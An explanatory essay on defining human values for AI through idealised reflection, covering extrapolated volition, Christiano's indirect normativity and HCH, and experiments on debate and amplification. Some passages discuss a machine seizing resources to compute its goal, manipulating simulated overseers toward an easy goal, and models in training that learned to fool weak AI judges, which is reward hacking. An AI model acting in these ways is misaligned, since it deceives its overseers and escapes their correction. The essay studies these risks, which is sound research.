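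When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the procedure considers how strong and clear each wish is, as well as how many people hold it. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, Yudkowsky thinks that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. Where the course of humanity is unpredictable, the AI should keep options open. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it should stop visibly and safely rather than guess.

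These rules were tentative. Within the same document, Yudkowsky moves those about degrees of agreement from the starting design to a sketch of what people might choose later, because he feared that a system built on compromise would never get enough agreement to replace its own rules. The first extrapolation is meant to find out what process people would want next, and that process might not be an extrapolation.

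The procedure also has no built-in protection for minorities. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation and would vote to exclude the other 20%. He refuses to rule this out with a bill of rights because he would expect to get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and because the programmers would then be deciding for everybody. He also rejects starting from each person's separate volition, because someone would have to fix the rules for how those volitions interact and no later vote could change them. A collective process, by contrast, could always choose to hand decisions back to individuals. He does consider a safeguard called the "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Even this is difficult, because many Americans of 1800 would have vetoed the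 America of 2000 if shown it.

### What the approach avoids

To decide whether the woman should have the lighter doughnut, someone using an error model must first estimate how impatient she is. Under ideal reflection, nobody has to measure her impatience, because she considers the lighter doughnut in good conditions and says what she thinks. She may also notice influences on her choices that no designer listed as errors.

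She can also leave questions open, or tell the machine to stop managing her lunches. Yudkowsky gives humanity the same option. If people's extrapolated wishes include not having the system act on extrapolated wishes, it replaces itself or shuts down. He contrasts this with plans to give an AI a short list of moral principles. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a machine that followed ten of them perfectly would override the rest.

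The designer still has to choose the conditions, though, and most of the objections are about that choice.

### Can one mind compare every life?

Firth's observer and Lonnie-Plus both have to know what each option is like from the inside. In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that this may be impossible when the options are whole lives.

Sobel asks how the ideally informed person could learn what each possible life is like. A written report leaves out what living the life feels like. Living each life in turn is no better, because some lives can be experienced only by someone who hasn't lived the others. Someone who grows up in a closed religious community and never considers leaving has an experience that a former stockbroker can't have, however long she lives in that community. Sobel considers making the person forget each life before starting the next, then remember all of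 them at the end. But it is unclear why anybody should trust the judgment of someone who has just remembered thousands of incompatible lives.

Rosati worries that to appreciate a life fully, a person may need the character traits of someone who would live it. A woman can't properly appreciate an adventurous life while she is timid, or a quiet one while she is adventurous. But she must have some traits when she compares the two, and those will incline her towards some lives over others. If all her traits were removed, it is doubtful that anyone recognisable would be left to ask. The resulting adviser may also be so unlike the actual woman that she has little reason to listen.

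Defenders can reply that few decisions require comparing every possible life. Lonnie-Plus needs to know about milk, water and dehydration. The woman needs a fair idea of two lunches, both of which she has eaten many times. This reply seems right for small choices, and it fits the way people seek advice from someone who knows more about the matter. It is much less convincing for questions such as whether to have children or what the long-term future should look like, and the proposals for AI are most ambitious on questions of this kind. Yudkowsky proposes trusting an extrapolation less the further it gets from what people can understand now, so he keeps the alien adviser mainly as a source of warnings.

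### Why idealise at all?

Someone who wants to know the time should ask a person with a working watch and good eyesight, because those conditions make the answer more accurate. David Enoch pointed out in 2005 that ideal-adviser theories can't justify their conditions this way. They define what is good for someone as whatever the adviser would want for her, so there is no separate fact for the adviser to get right. Enoch suspects that philosophers require the adviser to be informed, calm and imaginative because the theory would otherwise give embarrassing results, such as counting milk as good for Lonnie.

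One reply is that people want things for what those things are actually like. Fred wants the diamond, not the box, so a wish he forms while mistaken about what the box contains is hardly directed at what he would get. More information makes his wish fit its object better, even if there is no further fact about value. This is a good reason to count information as an ideal condition, but it doesn't extend to calmness, empathy or consistency, because the facts about a doughnut, for example, don't show that a calm person is the right one to judge it.

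Railton can also answer that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation, not because his adviser, Lonnie-Plus, would choose them. The adviser is a way of picking out those facts, so there is something for him to get right, at least about how to treat dehydration. Enoch could still ask why the facts that matter are the ones that would move this adviser rather than another.

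A designer can partly avoid the dispute over whether an ideal verdict *constitutes* what is good for the woman. Whether or not it does, she may prefer a machine that follows the verdict to one that follows her impulses. She can then choose to defer to it for ordinary practical reasons, and can limit or withdraw her deference. But the verdict loses its special authority and becomes one piece of advice among others.

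### Two careful procedures, two lunches

Suppose one designer gives the woman a quiet week at home. She eats well, reads an accurate summary of what each lunch does to her, and decides on Sunday after a good meal. Another designer gives her a month-long trial. She eats each lunch for two weeks at her usual hour, keeps a diary, and decides at noon on the last day, when she is hungry. Both procedures are unhurried and honest and give her the relevant facts.

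Suppose she rates the harm of a doughnut at 20 whether she is full or hungry, and rates the salad at zero. When she is well fed, she rates the doughnut's pleasure at 15, so she prefers the salad by 5. When she is hungry and has just spent two weeks eating doughnuts, she rates it at 25, so she prefers the doughnut by 5. A supporter of the quiet week will object that the trial let her appetite influence her judgment again. A supporter of the trial will reply that someone who is full is a bad judge of what a doughnut is worth to a hungry person. Averaging the two results gives a tie, and any other weighting favours one state of mind. She could go through both procedures, but she would still be either fed or hungry when she gave her final answer.

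More facts won't determine which of these procedures is *hers*, because she can learn everything about both lunches and still have to decide how much pleasure counts against health. This is Hume's gap between facts and values again.

The designer could ask which procedure she prefers. She may not have a view, or she may be as divided about procedures as she is about lunch, favouring the quiet week on Sundays and the trial at noon. Even a firm preference about procedures is only one of her preferences, as a craving is, so the designer would need a reason to let it overrule the others. People can also choose bad procedures. Someone might endorse one that fixes his present beliefs forever, and so never learn that they are false.

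We can't rule out that procedure just by saying he wouldn't choose it if he thought about it properly, because we would then have to define the ideal conditions for that thinking too. It also isn't enough for the people who complete a procedure to endorse it. The woman who finishes the quiet week may well approve of quiet weeks, and the one who finishes the trial may approve of trials, but a successfully brainwashed person would also approve of the brainwashing.

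The same difficulty makes it hard to distinguish being persuaded from being altered. Imagine a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. A committed altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She considers it a trap, though after reading it she would call the change an awakening. Full information presumably includes having read the novel. If her real values are by definition whatever the process produces, there is no other standard for deciding which description is correct. Adding more checks doesn't help much. If ten advisers thinking for a thousand years sounds reliable, a hundred advisers thinking for a million years sounds safer, so any limit looks arbitrary.

 

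Defenders have two main replies. The first is that, with enough time and information, nearly every sensible procedure might lead to the same answer. Nobody has proved or refuted this. The second is to tolerate some vagueness. People use the word "bald" without knowing how many hairs it allows, and a machine could likewise act where the reasonable procedures agree. After either the quiet week or the trial, for example, the woman would still want lunch without a lecture. Yudkowsky takes a similar view about humanity. He accepts that different starting definitions may settle into different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and he is content with any that makes a good place to live.

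Agreement on what to avoid is useful, but it doesn't decide between the salad and the doughnut. Betting on convergence is also riskier for people who already hold firm values than for people with no settled opinion, who lose little by deferring to a long reflection. A person who is sure that cruelty is wrong could lose something she cares about if the reflection led to a strange conclusion. At some point she may have to stop asking what her ideal self would say and make up her mind, and that decision would partly create her considered preference instead of uncovering it.

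### Does longer thinking lead to better judgment?

All these proposals assume that people tend to improve when given more time in good conditions. This assumption is most doubtful in ethics and philosophy. A physicist can run an experiment and a mathematician can check a proof, but someone thinking about what matters in life has no comparable test. Without one, people's conclusions tend to drift apart, as they do in politics and religion. A person thinking alone for years could easily get stuck or become obsessed, and this happens to groups too. Civilisation does seem to have made moral progress, but over centuries and under conditions that nobody fully understands or knows how to reproduce.

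Some of the conditions for good reflection may be limits that an idealisation would remove, such as being unable to edit one's own mind. A believer might want to make himself completely certain that God exists before he thinks any further. At present he can't, so he goes on thinking and may come to see that such certainty would have been a mistake. If he could edit his own mind, he could make himself certain immediately and end the inquiry there.

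Optimists answer that reflection only has to leave people somewhat wiser, with their values intact and able to keep reflecting, even if it doesn't solve philosophy. In one suggestion, an AI keeps a group of people safe and supplied for a hundred years and then asks them what to do next. They can ask for another hundred years, and their settlement can grow into a town or a small country if that helps them think. Sceptics doubt that people with enormous power within reach would keep voting to wait. They also point out that people who can make progress on easy questions won't necessarily make progress on hard ones.

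Estimates of the danger differ widely. In the online discussion of *decoupling deliberation from competition*, one participant guessed at a 10% risk from "easy" failures of deliberation, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10% from "hard" ones. Another gave a figure above 50%, though the two may not have been estimating the same thing. Both figures are guesses, and experiments on real deliberation have so far dealt with much smaller questions. The first participant's main worry about the easy failures was that people would lock in a poor view before they had finished thinking, and he or she favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment. The woman at the shop, for example, could instruct the machine to bring salad every day, but could not make the instruction impossible to cancel.

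## Formal definitions of judgment after ideal reflection

What the woman wants can be defined as the verdict she would reach after years of undisturbed thought, even if she never gets those years. If designers describe her and the conditions exactly enough, her verdict becomes a mathematical fact, like a digit of π that nobody has calculated yet, and a machine can try to estimate it.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI, and when he presented the idea for discussion in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he warned readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. The advantage of a precise goal was that people could object to something concrete.

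### A person, a computer and a number

The definition has three parts:

1. H is a mathematical description of one person's brain, which determines how that person would respond to anything they might see. Designers could record the person and define H as the simplest model that fits the recordings.
2. T is an idealised computer for H to work with. It has unlimited time and memory but can otherwise be ordinary, such as a version of the programming language Python that never runs out of space.
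3. U is whatever H finally outputs after working with T for as long as H likes. The machine's goal is to make U as high as possible.

Christiano expects that the first things a person would create with unlimited computing power would include a pleasant place to live and colleagues. H's colleagues could be copies of H, emulations of other people, or people found by simulating whole worlds like Earth. The output could therefore come at the end of a research project lasting centuries.

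In the 2012 discussion, Christiano describes H as outputting a single number, which the machine tries to control. The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives the more natural reading, that H outputs a utility function, which scores every possible outcome.

The number can depend on what the machine does, even though nobody can change the result of a fixed calculation. H can use T to simulate our world, including the machine, and base the number on what the simulated machine does. The real machine runs the same program as the simulated one, so if it decides to look after people, the simulated one does too and the number comes out high. One commenter compares this to a trade in which the machine, whose only goal is a high number, looks after our world, and the simulated people, who care about our world, give it a high number in return.

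Using a number lets the simulated people shape the machine's behaviour in detail. For instance, they could give a high number only if the machine replaces itself with a better design. But the scheme depends on the machine reasoning in an unusual way, as if its decisions affect the number. A machine that regarded the number as already fixed would have no reason to do anything.

### Acting on a goal nobody can compute

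*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). One line is enough to define that number. No computer could count the primes one by one, but mathematicians still know a good deal about how many there are. Roughly one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers below that limit is prime, so it would be a mistake to bet that at least a tenth of them are.

A machine could treat U in the same way, by estimating how H would judge each action. Suppose H is the woman, and the machine thinks there is a 60% chance that she would finally favour the salad and a 40% chance that she would favour the doughnut. It might estimate her scores like this:

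| Action | Her score if she finally favours the salad | Her score if she finally favours the doughnut | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bring a salad | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Bring a doughnut | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Ask her, then bring what she says | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Stop her eating lunch | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The row for asking assumes that her answer matches her final verdict and that the interruption carries a penalty of 0.02. If the machine can't ask, it should bring the doughnut, even though she would be more likely to favour the salad, because wrongly bringing the salad is worse than wrongly bringing the doughnut. It can also rule out starving her without knowing which lunch she would favour.

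Christiano assumes that people can be fairly sure, without simulating H, that H would disapprove of torture, and that a machine that can follow any reasoning people can follow will therefore know to avoid torture. A commenter challenges this assumption by varying the definition. Instead of recordings of H's brain, the designers supply a cryptographic hash of the recordings, a short code that is easy to calculate from them but practically impossible to reverse. They then define H by a search through all possible recordings for the one that matches the code.

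With unlimited computing power, the search finds the same person, so U hasn't changed. We would still know that torture is bad according to U, because we know whose brain it is, but a machine with only the formula could not work this out.

One reply is that the machine doesn't have to get everything from the formula. It can learn that people are good at predicting other people, and either copy their methods or ask them. The critic answers that the machine would need a usable model of a human before it could copy anyone's reasoning, and doubts that asking people would help when nobody knows how to formalise "torture". This second objection is weaker now that language models can discuss torture in ordinary words, but a machine would still have to connect those words to the formula.

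The machine might also decide that the best way to learn about U is to compute as much of it as possible, and seize all the resources it can to do so. The commenters coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a machine that would serve human values once it had worked them out, but might wreck the world before then. One commenter is less alarmed, because a machine clever enough to see that it should take control could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This commenter worries more that, with realistic computing power, the machine would never do anything.

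### What could go wrong for the simulated person

This definition has an advantage over an error model because H only has to behave as the person would. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out inferring a goal from a policy alone, but the definition doesn't require that inference.

They still have to find H, and the simplest program that reproduces a set of recordings might not behave like the person in new situations. Christiano has answered a related worry, that minds are too fragile to specify because a slight fault in a simulated brain would ruin it. He argues that this fragility helps, because a faulty model quickly makes bad predictions and observers can reject it. That is a good answer for situations like the ones in the recordings, but nobody has recordings of someone who has spent 200 years with an unlimited computer to check a model's predictions against.

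The designers also have to decide how much of the person to include. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses the example of hunger. Hunger makes people think less clearly and give less to others, which seems a reason to leave it out, but being able to suffer from it is part of what makes people care about others who are hungry, which seems a reason to keep it in. Perhaps H should feel hunger but never make decisions while hungry. Every such simplification is an ethical decision, even if it looks technical, and over centuries of simulated thought a small difference could change the result. The essay concludes that the proposal replaces questions about right and wrong with questions such as how long to run the simulation, and that people have even weaker intuitions about these.

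Life inside the simulation could also distort H's judgment. One commenter imagines being shut in a box for life to decide whether to cure someone's cancer, becoming resentful after ten years and giving the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano answers that H would have a pleasant environment and colleagues. Others reply that someone with unlimited comforts might put off the work forever. The first simulated person would also have to build a community, keep it productive and stop everyone's values from drifting, which one critic considers far too hard for one person. A decent person might also refuse to simulate whole worlds to find colleagues, because of the suffering those worlds would contain.

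The people in the simulation would probably realise that their situation was hypothetical, because they would find a computer with apparently infinite power. Christiano admits that in their place he would change his mind about the moral importance of hypothetical people. A critic adds that if they conclude that self-interest is right, they may direct the machine to serve them instead of us. The same problem could arise for the woman's lunch. If her simulated version decides that what matters most is "my own enjoyment", the machine needs a way to determine which of them "my" refers to.

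H could also accidentally hang the computer by running a program that never finishes. The designers could stop every program after a fixed time, such as a million years, but Christiano wants H to be able to run programs of any length. One commenter suggests giving T an instruction that reports whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no real computer can do this for every program, but T is a mathematical definition that nobody has to build.

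A more worrying problem could arise if the simulated people choose their number by predicting what the machine will do. The machine might then behave in whatever way leads them to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. One commenter considers this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. The proposed defence is for the simulation to take no input from the machine and to run no copy of it until the inhabitants know how to do so safely. Christiano adds that the inhabitants could watch the machine reasoning about them while they choose their number.

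The discussion *An argument against indirect normativity* covers a related danger, blackmail by other agents. One commenter replies that a distant attacker could use blackmail to take over an AI whose designers hadn't prepared for it, but that blackmail would threaten any AI that reasons about other agents' decisions in a similar way, wherever its goal came from.

### An oracle for one's own judgment

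A designer can ask an ideal judge to score either whole worlds or the machine's actions. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano suggests that a score for worlds might be useful for organising a machine, and leaves open whether a score for actions could replace it. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he asks only about actions.

That proposal gives a person an oracle for their own considered answers. Its formal definition works like this:

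1. Let J be the oracle, a function that takes any question and immediately returns an answer. Questions and answers are computer files of at most one gigabyte each.
2. Give the person a question Q. They have a few days to answer it by any means they like, including putting questions to J.
3. Write R(J) for the function that returns the person's final answer to each question when J is their oracle.
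4. J reflects the person's considered judgment if J = R(J).

When the last condition holds, a person who thinks for a few more days with J's help always reaches the answers J already gives. This is a precise version of reflective equilibrium. J is then a fixed point of R, meaning that applying R leaves it unchanged.

A fixed point may not exist if J has to give definite answers. Suppose the woman asks J whether she should have the salad, and always answers the opposite. Then neither yes nor no is a fixed point, because her answer never matches J's. But if J answers yes at random half the time, she also answers yes half the time, so a fixed point exists.

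Christiano therefore allows random answers and uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees at least one fixed point. For a single yes-or-no question, let x be the probability that J answers yes, and f(x) the probability that the person then answers yes. At x = 0, f(x) can't be lower than x, and at x = 1 it can't be higher. If f(x) changes smoothly as x changes, it must equal x at some point. It does change smoothly, because the person can consult J only a limited number of times in a few days, so a slight change in J's probabilities has only a slight effect on theirs. Brouwer's theorem extends this to any finite number of probabilities, which covers every possible answer to every possible question of up to a gigabyte.

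With such an oracle, a person who knows only the rules of chess could work out whether White can force a win from any position. If it is White's turn, the person lists White's moves and asks J whether White can force a win after each of them. If J answers yes for any move, the answer is yes. If it is Black's turn, J has to answer yes for every move. When the game is already over, the person can see the result without asking. Positions one move from the end therefore get the right answer, then positions two moves from the end, and so on back to the start.

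This fails if positions in the game can repeat. Suppose position A can lead only to position B, and B only back to A. The person answers for A whatever J answers for B, and answers for B whatever J answers for A. "White wins" is then a stable answer for both positions, and so is "White doesn't win", although the game is really a draw. Christiano notes that a careful person can avoid the problem, for instance by including a move count in each question so that every line of questions ends.

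The same method can carry out very long calculations one step at a time, or find the best plan for reaching the moon by repeatedly splitting the possible plans into two groups and comparing the best of each. Christiano also expects a person to use J to look for better ways of thinking by asking which experiments to run or what they have overlooked. He thinks such a person could arrive at physical theories as good as today's.

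### More than one equilibrium

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several. Suppose the question is whether the machine should ever overrule the woman at the shop door. J answers yes with probability x, independently each time. She asks J the question three times and goes with the majority. The probability that all three answers are yes is x³, and the probability that exactly two are is 3x²(1 − x), so she answers yes with probability:

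x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = 3x² − 2x³

A fixed point must satisfy 3x² − 2x³ = x, which rearranges to x(2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0, so x is 0, 1/2 or 1. J could always answer no, toss a fair coin, or always answer yes, and further reflection would leave any of these unchanged.

The coin toss is stable only if the probability is exactly a half. The table shows what happens if she starts with some other oracle and replaces it after each round with one that answers as she just did:

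| Starting chance of yes | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 35% | 28% | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% | 90% | 97% |

A small difference at the start grows into near-certainty one way or the other. "Her considered judgment" therefore doesn't refer to a single answer unless the designer also specifies where the process begins.

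She could partly escape this by sometimes ignoring J and working the question out from the evidence. Suppose that doing so leads her to yes 90% of the time. If she does this one time in five, there is only one fixed point, at which she answers yes about 98% of the time. If she does it only one time in ten, there are three fixed points again, at which she answers yes about 13%, 38% and 99% of the time. So she could settle into answering no most of the time even though her own thinking nearly always leads her to yes.

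### Checking one question in a hundred

To build J, Christiano assumes a prediction algorithm better than any that then existed. The machine keeps a log of questions and answers, and J answers a question by predicting what would come next in the log. For 99% of questions, nothing else happens. The other 1% of the time, the machine also gives the person a training question. They spend a few days on it with J's help, and their answer goes into the log.

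The log then contains only answers the person gave with J's help, so a perfect prediction of the next answer is the answer they would give with J's help. In other words, J = R(J). If each training question takes two days, the person works about two days for every 100 questions the machine asks. Christiano thinks similar tricks could reduce this further.

In his first version, the training questions were random files, almost all of which are gibberish. An algorithm could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question that made sense. The person might also behave oddly when a sensible question did turn up. If 100,000 coin tosses spelled out a question about scientific method, the person would have good reason to suspect a trick.

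Christiano fixes this by training the algorithm on the kinds of questions J actually has to answer. Half the time, the log records a training question with the person's answer, and the rest of the time it records a question that someone actually put to J, without an answer. The algorithm learns from the real questions what such questions look like, and then generates the training questions itself.

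None of this determines which fixed point J reaches. If J predicts that the woman will answer yes, she asks J three times, hears yes and answers yes, so the check confirms the prediction. The check would also have confirmed a prediction of no. Checking more often would not help, because either prediction would be correct.

### People consulting copies of themselves

Christiano later gave a similar idea a shorter name, HCH, in *Humans consulting HCH*. A person can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had access to the same machine. The person in effect consults a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name contains itself, as the process does. Christiano called HCH the best precise model he had of a person's enlightened judgment, but also a pretty problematic one.

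For the woman's lunch, one copy could look into how doughnuts affect her afternoons, another into her health, and a third into why she orders salads. The third copy might ask further copies about her colleagues.

HCH satisfies J = R(J), because the machine answers as the person would with the machine's help. It can therefore have several fixed points too. To avoid this, researchers can build it up in levels. The person answers alone at level 0, consults level 0 at level 1, and consults level 1 at level 2. Any finite number of levels gives a single result. In the majority-vote example, if the woman answers yes 60% of the time alone, she does so 97% of the time at level 5. But the answers don't always converge as levels are added. If she always contradicts the level below, the answer alternates between yes and no forever.

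A comment on Christiano's post points out that each level of a predicted version needs its own round of training, so training infinitely many levels could never finish. Using real people instead would take more than 11 billion of them if each person asked ten questions and the process went ten levels down.

It is doubtful whether HCH would match one person thinking for a very long time. Each copy starts afresh and knows only what the question tells it, so the process may miss anything that takes years of practice to learn. Defenders reply that HCH doesn't have to match a long-lived thinker, as long as a large team of copies of someone who isn't an expert could together do as well as an expert. (Researchers can test this more easily with trained approximations, such as AI systems that debate in front of a human judge.)

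The copies also share the person's mistakes. If the woman is hungry when she begins, so is every copy. If hunger leads her to the wrong answer 60% of the time, five levels of majority voting raise the chance of a wrong answer to 97%, just as they would for a right answer.

### Answers that corrupt the reader

Christiano considers a worse kind of fixed point in *Implementing our considered judgment*. He calls an answer V a virus if it makes anyone who reads it answer their own question with V. If J always returns V, the person does too, so V counts as their considered judgment about everything.

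He thinks this extreme case is unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions without consulting J, and they would be unlikely to answer those with V. In a milder, more plausible version, someone who searches through every possible argument for the best one may find one that is extremely persuasive but wrong, and pass it on.

Christiano's defence is to check everything extensively. Before reading an answer, the person can ask J whether reading it would lead them into a mistake. They can also repeat each comparison in different ways and divide the work into very small steps. He compares this to computing with unreliable parts, which works only if the checks remove errors faster than they add new ones. Suppose each answer draws on ten others, and each corrupted answer has a 5% chance of getting past the checks and corrupting the reader's own answer. If 1% of answers at one level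 are corrupted, about 0.5% will be corrupted at the next, and the share will keep shrinking. If the chance is 20% instead, the share doubles to about 2% and keeps growing.

Christiano expects careful people to stay on the safe side of that line, but this is an intuition he hasn't tested. The checks also rely on J, so if J is already corrupt, they provide little assurance that an answer is safe to read. His fallback is to allow only chains of questions that are certain to end, like the chess positions with a move count. That removes the circular answers, but a misleading argument could still be passed up the chain.

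### Minds too limited to benefit

A four-year-old with an oracle for her own considered judgment would still have nothing useful to say about political economy and would play terrible chess, because she wouldn't think to ask it how to approach either one. An adult may seem just as limited to a much wiser mind.

Christiano hopes there is a threshold, and that adults with a few days to think are above it. They know to ask which method to use and have time to make sense of the answer. This is fairly convincing in chess, because an adult who applies the method correctly would probably play perfectly, however bad a player they were before. But questions about what to value have no equivalent of checkmate to define success. Christiano accepts that if there is no such threshold, the child's failure strongly suggests adults would fail too, though he still expects their considered judgment to be much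 wiser than their current judgment.

However often people consult the oracle, it can't tell them a fact such as the exact weight of Mars if they don't have the evidence and can't collect it in a few days. Christiano doesn't regard this as a serious fault, because the right answer to "What should the machine do?" may be "an experiment". The woman could likewise tell the machine to bring her each lunch for a week and then ask her again.

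### Later definitions

Critics have also questioned whether such a procedure can define a person's values at all. We can describe ways it might go wrong, such as the ideal surroundings corrupting the simulated people. If we would call that a failure, we must mean something by "values" other than what the procedure produces.

MetaEthical.AI is a later attempt at a formal definition that draws more on philosophy. It locates a person's values in what it calls their fundamental norms. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* prefers Christiano's 2012 version because it assumes less about what morality is. They also doubt that fundamental norms determine people's moral views, which seem to depend heavily on people's surroundings and how they compete for status. Some people may want to freeze their views to protect their standing.

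Christiano later moved away from his 2012 version, which used a simulated person with an unlimited computer. He worried that a machine capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and that people in such strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions. In his revised version, the people whose judgment counts live ordinary lives in the real world, protected by their AI. Each says what they want their own future to be like, or leaves the decision to a later person, who can do the same. The machine mostly has to predict how people will answer and how the world will develop, which a machine seeking power would need to do anyway.

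A critic replied that a long chain of such decisions could end with someone in a very unlikely world, and that a machine could gain power without ever learning to predict that world. Christiano's answer is to rely on people as similar as possible to those who will actually exist. But people late in the chain might become wiser and discover that something went wrong earlier. If they report it, the machine will choose a different path and they will never exist, so they may keep quiet. Christiano writes that it isn't clear how to handle that.

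## What experiments show about assisted reflection

Researchers have given people minutes or days of help with reflection and compared their answers before and after, but nobody can test whether centuries of simulated thought would improve people's judgment.

A study can measure whether people's answers become more accurate, if its questions have known answers. It can also measure whether a new view is stable, meaning that people still hold it months later, and whether they endorse it, meaning that they approve of the view or of how they reached it. A view can be stable and endorsed but rest on inaccurate beliefs. For example, an AI could use false claims about doughnuts to talk the woman into eating salads, and a year later she might still be eating them and be glad of the advice.

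### Amplification and debate

Amplification and debate are attempts to approximate good conditions for thinking with the people and computers that exist. Amplification helps a person with a hard question by splitting it up:

1. The person breaks the question into smaller ones.
2. AI assistants answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines the results into an answer to the original question.
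4. Engineers train a new assistant to give such combined answers directly.
5. The person starts again with the new assistant, which can handle harder questions than the old ones could.

Each round brings the assistant closer to HCH, the chain of people consulting copies of themselves.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend different answers and respond to each other's arguments. A person or a weaker AI then decides which answer is right. If engineers use debate for training, they reward the winner. The hope is that a convincing lie is harder to construct than to expose, which would make honesty the winning strategy. The judge must be able to recognise the better argument but doesn't have to be an expert.

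Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In the standard version, they make the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, received some form of help, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. One form of help was a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which took three turns each of up to 100 words.

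Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 judges assess claims about COVID-19, on which people already had strong opinions. Half the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical. They completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, and could question the AI systems, which had scientific sources to cite.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and let them consult a language model. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its own answers were correct 75% of the time.

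| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Conversation with a model that is usually right | 55% | 71% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies that tested it, but the 16-point gain in the 2026 study is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing. The consultancy group started higher, so it had less to correct. The two groups finished about 9 points apart, and with roughly 100 people in each condition, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

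The COVID-19 study shows more clearly what an opponent adds. When a consultant argued for the right answer, 75% of the judges who had been wrong switched to it, but when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, 51% of the judges who had been right gave up the right answer. Judges with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptical judges improved with both consultancy and debate, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

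Outperforming a consultant that is wrong half the time is weak evidence that people can improve on ordinary advice, because real assistants are wrong less often. Participants in the *Confirmation bias* study did much better with the model than alone, but they would have done better still by always accepting its answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, though it helped when the model was wrong.

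In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had people check a model's long answers by researching them online. The participants became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Nearly every account of ideal reflection includes having more information, but how people use that information also matters.

Talking to other people didn't help much either. Carro and colleagues had some judges discuss a debate in small groups for up to ten minutes after reading it, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Counting people's separate votes worked better, with the majority right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Ten minutes with strangers is a poor test of Yudkowsky's idea that people develop their values together, but the result gives no reason to assume that discussion alone makes people wiser.

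### AI systems as judges

A person can't sit through a debate about every decision a machine makes all day, so designers would like another AI to do most of the judging. The results for AI judges are mixed. In the 2026 study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped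 when it was better than the judge at spotting mistakes and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it, though with only five pairings this explanation is still a hypothesis. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit.

In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. With debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. A study led by Zachary Kenton in the same year included mathematics and coding problems that the judge could see in full. On those problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in Khan's experiment probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

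The woman choosing her lunch could learn from a debate how a doughnut would affect her afternoon, but neither debater is obviously a better judge than she is of how much that should count against the pleasure of eating it.

Debaters can also learn during training to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and held up for much longer. But in early trials the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also limited how well it could explain a real mistake.

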